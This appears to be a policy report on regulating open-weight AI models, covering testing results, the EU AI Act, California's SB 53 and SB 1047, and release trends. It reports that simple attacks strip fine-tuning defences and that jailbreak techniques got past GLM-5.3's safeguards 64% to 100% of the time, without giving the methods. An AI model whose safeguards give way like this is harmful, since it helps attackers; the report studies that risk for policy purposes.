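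Research in 2026 has not produced a reliable safeguard that developers can train into a finished model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that simple attacks can overcome defences meant to resist fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that researchers have tested their defences against different attacks and with different measures, which makes their claims hard to compare. It offers a common test and applies it to 21 open models, some with added defences, under nine kinds of modification, including ordinary fine-tuning with no harmful intent.

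Developers also have to filter training data before they train a model, but a release test comes afterward. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter didn't work, and may then have to start again. A developer that can't afford to retrain a model that fails the test has to hold it back, offer it through an API or publish a smaller model.

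### What government testers found

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test open models and publish some of the results. They ran most of these tests after the weights were public, but the results indicate what a compulsory pre-release test would have found.

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it to be the most capable model from a Chinese developer, but less capable than the leading American models. A rule that applied only to frontier models would not have covered it.

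UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the model's weights. Moonshot had launched it through its own service on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27. The institutes published their results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

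The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

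Z.AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3 by early September, and on September 17 CAISI named it the most capable open model at hacking. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model wrote working attack programs in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and gains if customers distrust open models, but the two governments' institutes found similar weaknesses in other open models. Z.AI had finished its own safety evaluations before it published the weights, so completing tests does not guarantee strong safeguards.

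When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had curbed the model's hacking ability, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Yet the model matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's December test and was the first open model to get that far. The networks in that test were better protected than the one Kimi K3 had faced, though neither model completed the hardest of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro might have been even more capable without the curbs, but it kept a great deal of its hacking ability.

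| Model | Hacking ability | Safeguards | When the results came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% on browser flaws; step 11 of 32 on average | Hardly hindered the testers | After the weights |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Close to Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks, weaker on the simulated network | Occasional refusals, which did not stop the tests | After the weights |
| Kimi K3 | 32% on browser flaws; step 17 of 32 on average, with one complete attack in ten attempts | Did not prevent attack attempts | Four days before the weights |
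| GLM-5.3 | Working attack programs in 50 of 410 attempts | Failed 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests | After the weights |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Level with Claude Mythos 5 on three new networks | Refused no tasks | 34 days after the weights |

The institutes did not train the models to be better hackers, so these were not worst-case tests in OpenAI's sense. AISI thinks its July results slightly understate what GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could do at their best. A compulsory test modelled on OpenAI's would probably have measured at least as much ability as the table shows.

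### Marginal risk and a series of small steps

NTIA's marginal risk standard counts only the harm that a release adds to what is already possible. Wallace and colleagues gave this standard more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a company can do little about an open model once its weights are published.

The standard is weak because a series of small increases can each pass the test and still add up to a dangerous model. Suppose that models become dangerous at 60 points on some scale, that the best open model has 50, and that a rule allows each release to exceed the best open model by up to five. Three developers then publish models with 54, 58 and 62 points in turn. All three pass, although the third is dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

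Open models also got better at hacking in steps during 2026. In June the best one stalled about a third of the way through the 32-step network. In July its successor got about halfway and occasionally finished. By November an open model could complete attacks on better-protected networks. A regulator who compared each model only with the one before it could have called several of these gains small.

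Either of two changes would close the gap in the rule. The regulator could compare every release with the best open model on a fixed date, and then the model with 58 points would already fail. Or it could add an absolute limit at 60, which would stop the third model. But both changes would keep blocking releases after a developer not covered by the law had published an equally dangerous model. The rule would then burden the developers who obey it and protect very few people.

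The result also depends on whether the comparison includes closed models. GLM-5.3 did slightly worse than Claude Mythos Preview, which was five months older, so judged by ability alone it added nothing. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and attackers could not download it. Fasano and colleagues therefore conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they accept that it also helps defenders. An estimate of marginal risk should compare a new model with what attackers could already use.

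### What testing costs

Running an existing test costs very little. AISI estimates that, at the developers' listed prices, one attempt at the 32-step network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Martin reports that each successful attack on the newer networks cost about $42 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Training costs far more. OpenAI says the final training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If an hour costs $2, that comes to $4.2 million, about 9,000 times the price of ten attempts with GLM-5.2.

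A worst-case test can cost far more, because the tester has to do what an attacker would do. If OpenAI had spent $1 million on computing, the low end of the budget it assumed for an attacker, it would have bought 500,000 hours, nearly a quarter of the hours used in the training run. The same amount is about 12% of the cost of training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP at the same efficiency. It is 50 times the cost of training a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, which would be roughly $20,000. The largest developers could afford to run worst-case tests on this scale, but it would be absurd to require them of the smallest, which is a good argument for some kind of threshold.

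Expert time adds to the cost of testing. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs take one of its biology tests to measure how well people do on it, and recruited 12 more for another. Specialists also have to build the simulated networks, and build harder ones when models improve. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on its easiest hacking challenges because they no longer help it assess the risk.

Time may matter more to developers than money. The joint test of Kimi K3 appeared a week after the model's launch, but it was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a few of their tests, and their overall estimate of its ability had a wide margin of error. AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro came more than six weeks after Moonshot introduced the model. Waiting for those results before publishing the weights would have delayed their release by 34 days, unless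 AISI could have worked faster.

### Would a strong open model pass?

gpt-oss-120b passed OpenAI's test because it was not capable enough to fail. Even in July 2025, OpenAI was treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expect that small open models could reach that level too if progress continues, and that developers would then need new methods to release them safely.

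For the models of 2026, the outcome would depend on how the law defined failure. All five models in the table would have passed under a rule against models that clearly surpass the best closed models. A rule against models that can break into a small, poorly defended company network on their own would have applied to Kimi K3, if one success in ten attempts is enough. All five would have failed a requirement that safeguards survive modification, since their safeguards barely worked even before anyone modified the models.

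In practice the effects have been milder because the developers decided what to do with the results. OpenAI waited a few weeks, but Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on schedule, four days after two governments reported that the model's safeguards did not prevent attacks. The same day, Willison (2026) found seven companies already selling access to the model through one online marketplace. Moonshot's later curbs and Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 suggest that concern about misuse can change how companies release models, though neither company was responding to a failed official test.

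GLM-5.3 had a poor test result, but by October 6, more than a month after Z.AI published it, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attacks publicly attributed to it, according to Blanco. This gives opponents of a stricter rule some evidence against banning such models, but a month is a short time, and nobody keeps central records of what downloaded models do.

At current capability levels, requiring developers to test their models and report the results would probably delay releases by weeks and encourage developers to filter their training data or release in stages. Requiring models to pass the tests could block the strongest open models, most likely because of their hacking ability. In biology, a developer may be able to remove much of the danger by filtering training data, using less than 1% of its training compute. Nobody has shown that filtering works for hacking, so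 a developer whose model failed a hacking test would probably have to offer it only through an API.

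## What developers did as the rules arrived

Developers kept publishing open-weight models after the EU's duties began in August 2025 and after California's law took effect in January 2026. However, Meta and Tencent changed their terms to bar European developers from using certain models, and in 2026 Meta began keeping its best models closed while publishing others. The companies seldom cited safety testing as a reason, and privacy law, copyright or business strategy explains most of these decisions at least as well as safety testing does.

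| Period | Rules | Releases and company decisions |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | AI Act published and in force | Meta publishes Llama 3.1 405B worldwide but bars EU developers from multimodal Llama 3.2 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | None of the main dates | DeepSeek publishes V3 and R1; Tencent excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea from two licences |
| July to August 2025 | EU Code of Practice published; EU duties begin on August 2 | Mistral accepts the Code and Meta refuses; OpenAI publishes gpt-oss |
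| January to April 2026 | California's SB 53 in force | Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba Qwen3.5; Meta launches Muse Spark as a closed model |
| July to August 2026 | EU enforcement begins on August 2 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3; Meta publishes the small Muse Glimmer |
| September to November 2026 | EU enforcement continues | Meta publishes Muse Spark Open and keeps Muse Wonder closed; Mistral releases Large 4; Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro |

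### Models withheld from Europe

In July 2024, days after the EU published the AI Act in its official journal, Meta announced that it would not offer its next multimodal Llama model there. Multimodal models work with images, audio or video as well as text. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the dispute concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, although the timing points to the AI Act. Meta wanted to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by Europeans, and had to pause in June after regulators objected. According to heise online's *Meta*, it was unclear at the time whether the GDPR, the AI Act or the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms, was responsible.

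Meta still planned to launch the model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical privacy law. The UK has no AI Act, so the Act could explain the difference, but so could Meta's claim that EU regulators were slower than others to interpret existing law. Llama 3.1 405B is better evidence. Meta published this text-only model in the EU that same month, though training it took almost four times the compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. If the Act's safety duties had been the obstacle, Meta would have had more reason to withhold that model than the smaller multimodal ones.

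The exclusion covers people living in the EU and companies based there. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* kept it for the multimodal models, and Durner reports in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face's pages for Llama 3.2 blocked downloads from the EU. But according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based elsewhere may use the models, even with programmers in a European office, and may sell products containing them to Europeans. A start-up in Berlin therefore lost access to a model that its American competitor could build into an app for German customers. Because the restriction did little to keep the technology away from European consumers, it is hard to see as a safety measure.

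Meta has since brought multimodal models to Europe. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the AI Act requires, lists April 8, 2026, as the date Muse Spark, a closed model, went on the EU market, eight months after the Act's duties began to apply.

Tencent's licence for its picture generator HunyuanImage 3.0 does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). Tencent had used the same wording for a video generator in December 2024 and for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, which makes three-dimensional objects, in January 2025. Tencent gives no reason in the clause. Safety laws are unlikely to explain the whole list, because the UK had no general AI law and South Korea's parliament passed one only after the first of these licences. Tencent may have been concerned about privacy law, which is strict in all three places, or about copyright, since developers train picture and video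 generators on large collections of other people's work.

Such a clause mainly deters people who read licences. In a forum post titled *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan, a user in the EU, asks whether he may put videos made with Tencent's model on YouTube or should avoid the model entirely. A company's lawyers would probably advise against using it.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The EU published its voluntary Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, and Meta refused to sign it eight days later. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Other developers of open-weight models signed it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including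 Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, but not Nvidia or the Chinese developers.

An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 names. Eight are no longer on it and one is new, but none of the eight is a prominent model developer.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. That chapter contains the Code's most demanding provisions on testing, including outside evaluation. For xAI, at least, safety testing was evidently more acceptable than the rest of the Code.

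A developer that refuses to sign the EU Code of Practice is still subject to the AI Act. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) lists lighter scrutiny and smaller fines as the expected benefits of signing. A company might refuse because it disliked the Code's copyright terms, wanted to pressure Brussels politically, or thought it could comply more cheaply in its own way. The American government had also criticised the Code.

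Signing the Code is a poor predictor of whether a company publishes weights. OpenAI signed, and it published gpt-oss three days after the EU's duties began, following a delay for safety testing. Anthropic signed but still publishes no weights. Moonshot and DeepSeek did not sign, and they publish the weights of their best models. Meta did not sign either, and its releases stopped for about a year, but several other things also changed at the company that summer.

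### Meta's closed flagships

In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, which was closed, unlike the Llama models. It was Meta's first new model in a year and the first from its nine-month-old Superintelligence Labs, according to *Life After Llama*. In August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and can run on a home computer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that it has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In October, Meta published the much larger Muse Spark Open, shortly after launching the more advanced Muse Wonder as a closed model.

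Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not publish its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The security reason could reflect a real worry about misuse. It could also help justify a commercial decision, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in keeping it from competitors. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, although Meta generally does the same.

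Meta also had commercial reasons to change course before the EU's duties began. Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025. On OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, though the data count only the ten most-used open models each month. A company in that position might well replace its research team and release strategy regardless of the law.

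Two news reports connect Meta's new strategy with the AI Act. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the open-source exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, as a frontier release probably would. But closed models that pose systemic risk have the same statutory duties, so losing the exemption removes an advantage of publishing the weights without creating one for keeping them private. The Code's call for safeguards that survive fine-tuning burdens open models more than closed ones, and liability may too, so either is a more plausible deterrent to open release.

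It is also doubtful that Muse Spark Open benefits from the exemption, though Kitson presents it as a way to do so. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers, but apparently not all, use the model for free. If the licence requires the largest companies to get separate permission, it doesn't qualify. Muse Glimmer is more likely to benefit because its licence has no such limits.

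Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time, so by the standard formula it would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at about 40 trillion training tokens. If Meta used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the total would be 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Outsiders can't tell which duties apply without Meta's token count.

Meta's safety reporting has changed more clearly than its willingness to publish weights. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. For Muse Spark Open, Meta added extra safety training, reported that the model met the framework's thresholds for release, put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report. Disclosure rules are meant to produce this kind of behaviour, but Meta did not attribute the change to any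 law. It may also have been protecting its reputation, since the model was about to become the most capable American open-weight one.

### What developers kept publishing

Chinese developers published models of every size. They released GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash after August 2025, and Qwen3.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 after January 2026. American releases included gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Amazon's Ergo. In Europe, Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4 in autumn 2026. Mistral is the clearest case of a developer that could not easily avoid EU law, because it is based in Paris. It responded by signing the Code and building a larger model.

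These releases are weaker evidence against a deterrent effect than they appear, because the heaviest duties applied to few of them. Kimi K3 is probably above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and V4-Pro, Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 might be. California's record is even less informative, because no leading open model is known to have reached SB 53's compute threshold.

The United States was ahead of China in open models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP when the EU's duties began. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above that threshold includes at least four with public weights, three American and one French. China has probably since released an open model at that scale, Kimi K3. Hedlin cites a broader count of significant models released in 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China, and one each from France and the UK, but it combines open and closed models, so it doesn't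 show which country led in open ones.

### Where users went

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. Between March 2025 and March 2026, cumulative downloads rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion for Chinese models, from 177 million to 723 million for American models, and from 65 million to 163 million for European models. Chinese models therefore received about 62% of the downloads in those twelve months, American models 32% and European models 6%.

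The shift is larger among derivative models. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives started from a Chinese model, up from 10% in November 2023. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for nearly all of that. The share based on European models fell from 58% in January 2024, when Mistral's early models were popular, to 4%. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

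The table shows how many of the ten most-downloaded models in each size class come from developers based in each region, using Lambert and Brand's figures for May 2026. Downloads are totals since release, so older models have had longer to accumulate them.

| Parameters | Chinese | American | European | Most downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 4 | 5 | 1 | Qwen3-0.6B, 108 million |
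| 1–5 billion | 7 | 3 | 0 | Qwen3-VL-2B, 207 million |
| 7–9 billion | 4 | 4 | 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, 152 million |
| 10–50 billion | 5 | 4 | 1 | gpt-oss-20b, 68 million |
| 50–100 billion | 5 | 5 | 0 | Llama 3.1 70B, 22 million |
| 100–250 billion | 5 | 1 | 4 | gpt-oss-120b, 38 million |
| Over 250 billion | 8 | 2 | 0 | DeepSeek-R1, 25 million |

The Chinese lead is greatest among the largest models, which are also most likely to fall under safety rules. Both American entries in that class are versions of Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024. Four of the Chinese entries came out after the EU's duties began. One would expect this pattern if regulation had discouraged American companies from publishing large models and users had turned to Chinese ones.

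The timing does not fit that explanation well. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, when DeepSeek published V3. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in late July 2025, just before the EU's duties began, and were 23 million ahead by the end of that month. The lead grew to 428 million by March 2026, continuing a trend that had started well before the duties did. The AI Act also binds Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, though some of them may expect weaker enforcement.

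Another difficulty is that most downloaded models are almost certainly too small for the EU's testing duties to affect them. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads, and a model with 9 billion would need some 185 trillion training tokens to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Alibaba has built much of its lead on these small models. Its Qwen models had 154 million downloads in February 2026, more than twice the combined total of the next eight major developers.

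Price and availability explain more of the Chinese models' success. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), these models win largely on price, because any hosting company can offer them and competition drives the price towards the cost of computing. The paper also attributes their success to irregular American releases, because developers can't plan around the next one. The leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear that competitors will distil them. The institute proposes exempting laboratories' cooperation on security from antitrust law if they agree to publish capable models on a schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations.

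The success of gpt-oss supports this account. A week after its release, gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age, and after six months it had 20 times as many. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 had fewer downloads than the tenth-ranked model in their own size class throughout. Users evidently had no settled preference for Chinese models, and many chose an American one when a good one was available.

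Downloads are a rough measure of use. Automated software tests download small models repeatedly, while a cloud company may download a large model once and serve it to millions of customers. Lambert and Brand also sort downloads by the developer's country, not the user's, so their figures can't show whether Europeans switched models more than users elsewhere.

### How to find an effect

A simple count of open releases before and after the EU's rules took effect in the summer of 2025 would greatly overstate the rules' influence, because much else changed within a few months. Llama 4 disappointed its users, Meta set up a new laboratory, Chinese models took the lead in downloads, and OpenAI published its first large open-weight language model in years.

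A better method compares models that a rule covers with models it doesn't:

effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

Suppose developers published the weights of 12% of covered models before the rule and 8% after it, while the share among uncovered models rose from 50% to 52%. The estimated effect is −4 − 2 = −6 percentage points. Subtracting the change among uncovered models removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general loss of enthusiasm for openness.

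The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the rule. That is questionable because large models cost far more to train, and investors may increasingly want companies to charge for them. The gap in openness between large and small models could then widen without any law. Developers can also move a model into the uncovered group by training it just below the threshold, so the rule itself would make that group look more open.

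There are also too few large open models to detect a change in release rates reliably. Four (12%) of the 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP on Epoch AI's list have public weights. Even if none of the next 33 did, the drop could be due to chance, because four open models scattered at random among 66 would all land in the same half about 11% of the time. A researcher would need about 350 models in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 6% at the usual level of statistical significance. Kumar and Manning expect only about 165 in total by the end of 2028.

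A researcher could instead compare the same model's availability in the EU and elsewhere. Its cost, quality and developer couldn't explain a difference, because they are the same in both places. If the AI Act's safety duties drove companies away, licences that exclude the EU should have become more common after August 2025, mainly for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta and Tencent both began excluding the EU earlier, and Tencent's exclusions cover image and video generators. The researcher would still need to separate the AI Act's effects from those of privacy and copyright law, which also differ outside the EU.

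This comparison between regions would miss any effect that is the same everywhere. For example, if European rules contributed to Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed, the weights are unavailable in California and India too.

Lambert and Brand measure adoption and do not test how regulation affected releases. Records of what companies planned to release would help answer that question more than another count of what they published. Constantin reports that in early September 2026, a month after EU enforcement began, Meta still intended to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and had not decided about version 1.3. Muse Spark Open followed in October. A researcher could collect such announcements, with their dates and any later cancellations, and at least ask the companies that changed their plans what had happened in between.

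## The dispute over California's SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) on September 29, 2024, so predictions about its effects on open-weight releases were never tested. Opponents argued that the bill would stop developers from publishing weights. Some of their premises were no longer true of the final text, which would not have covered any open model then available.

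### What the bill required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could have changed only with inflation.

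Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests for "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model committing serious crimes with little human oversight, as well as other harms of similar gravity.

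Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would have barred release if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

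Despite this ban, SB 1047 was not an approval rule, because developers needed no licence or clearance from the government, as Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. They would judge the risk themselves, and the attorney general could challenge their judgment in court. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million of training compute, that is $10 million and then $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

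The attorney general could seek these fines only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final text set no such condition for court orders, which Anthropic (2024) called "still a vector for overreach". But Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, notes that under existing California law, courts grant such orders only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. The attorney general might therefore have been able to block a release in advance, but only with strong evidence.

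### Would it have ended open releases?

Opponents of the bill argued that developers would stop publishing model weights because they would be responsible for other people's modified copies, could not shut those copies down, and could not certify that nobody would find a catastrophic use for them. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote, "The natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models." The start-up incubator Y Combinator called the shutdown requirement a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to GZERO Media.

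The premise about modified copies was largely correct. In April, the industry group Chamber of Progress (2024) objected that the bill counted dangerous capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned a model. Under the May version, another company could alter a model indefinitely without becoming responsible for it, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Later amendments treated a company as the responsible developer if it did enough fine-tuning.

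Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, presents the $10 million fine-tuning threshold, added in August, as protection for open source. It protected people who spent less than that on fine-tuning a model, but Consumer Watchdog explains that the original developer remained responsible in those cases. Brookings cites evidence that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, far below the threshold.

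The threshold for shifting responsibility to a fine-tuner was also higher than the bill's supporters suggested. According to their campaign page, *Setting the Record Straight*, the fine-tuner became responsible for safety once its training costs exceeded $10 million. The final text also required 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning, which cost about $30 million at 2024 prices, so the original developer was still responsible if fine-tuning cost between $10 million and about $30 million.

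SB 1047's wording may have left a gap in the original developer's liability for copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. The bill listed a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than that, so, read literally, it did not cover a copy whose refusals someone had removed for a few dollars. A court might have treated this as a drafting error, because the bill also required the developer to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. The court could also have found that the original model "materially enabled" the harm because it was so easy to alter. Calvin explains that this phrase would have spared a developer whose model gave the attacker no real help.

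SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for violations to users in exchange for access to a model, so an open-weight developer could not have used its licence to avoid that liability.

The claim that SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down models outside their control was arguable in July but wrong by the end of August. After amendments in June, the shutdown duty applied to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but the text also listed "a covered model" without that condition. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) concluded that developers would have to be able to shut down every covered model, including those they didn't control. Wiener replied to Lofgren that the duty ended once a developer had open-sourced a model, and the August amendments extended the control condition to covered models.

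In a law firm's analysis, *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, Meyer and Tsang (2024) still found the meaning of "control" unclear for published models. But it is hard to see how a developer controls a file on someone else's computer. Their better objection is that developers also had to protect covered models against "unsafe post-training modifications". It is difficult to say what protection is reasonable when a developer publishes a model so that people can modify it.

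Lofgren also feared that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off. Under the final text, that risk applied to models behind an API, which would have given entrepreneurs a reason to prefer downloaded weights.

The claim that developers would have to certify unknown uses was exaggerated from the start, but it identified a real difficulty. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote that the bill required developers to certify outcomes that would be "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify". They compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. The version they criticised required "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. It defined that assurance as less than "full certainty or practical certainty", and a ransom note would not have counted as a critical harm.

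The bill originally required developers to sign their certifications under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, although Brookings points out that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. In August, Wiener removed the perjury clause and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. Developers would still have had to judge how dangerous a model could become in other people's hands, but they would not have broken the law if they took reasonable care and made an honest mistake.

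The remaining prediction was that developers would stop publishing their models. Brookings accepts that the bill would have made open release harder if a jury found it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions, but argues that this matters only where existing negligence law wouldn't already lead to the same result. The bill would have added more than Brookings acknowledges, because the attorney general could have sued even if no victim was able to, and the developer's own published protocol would have been evidence in court.

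Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, written before the August amendments, predicted that Meta's lawyers would advise against publishing any model above the threshold. It discussed whether Meta could defend a release by showing that the model also helped people prevent cyberattacks. The change to a reasonable care standard would have strengthened that defence, because courts can weigh benefits in negligence cases. The article predicted that open releases would continue with weaker models below the threshold, while stronger models above it would be closed.

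Some supporters would have welcomed that result. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI. He and the bill's opponents could expect the same response from developers and still disagree about the bill, because they had different views of how dangerous the largest open models would become.

### Who argued what, and why

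Meta was the leading American publisher of open weights. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Andreessen Horowitz described itself in its letter as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. The AI start-up of computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, another prominent opponent, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

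The supporters had interests and commitments too. Anthropic, which publishes no weights, would have avoided the problems with modified copies that worried Meta. It asked for changes to the bill, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. The most important sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Understanding AI reports that its head, Dan Hendrycks, saw an 80% chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk. Someone who believes that might see fewer open releases as a benefit, which is a reason to check the sponsors' assurances about open source against the bill's text.

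Academics disagreed about the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "remarkably light-touch" because it relied on companies' own risk assessments and did not impose strict liability. Researchers from several University of California campuses signed a statement opposing the bill, according to CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the state's chamber of commerce.

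The letters are useful as legal criticism. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, pointed out a real defect in the shutdown requirement, which Wiener then fixed. But the letters are much weaker evidence of what developers would have done, because a company that opposes a bill gains by predicting that it will withdraw products and loses nothing if it later releases them anyway.

Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz cited Meta's decision that July to withhold its multimodal models from Europe as a precedent, but that dispute was mainly about privacy law. Andreessen Horowitz also cited a possible delay by Apple, which the article it referred to attributed to the EU's law on large technology platforms.

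Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 overtook the best American open model in December 2024, less than three months after Newsom vetoed the bill. If he had signed it, many people would have blamed the bill for DeepSeek's lead.

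Bengio and colleagues wrote that rejecting the bill's basic measures would be a historic mistake, and predicted that this would become more evident within a year. Open models have since become much better at hacking, but in July 2026 Buytaert still knew of no public evidence that one had made catastrophic harm much easier.

### How many open models it would have covered

No open model of the time reached SB 1047's compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, used 38% of that amount. Understanding AI estimated that 10²⁶ FLOP cost roughly $100 million in 2024, so Llama's training compute would have cost about $38 million. Meyer and Tsang report that no publicly known model, open or closed, had exceeded 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2024.

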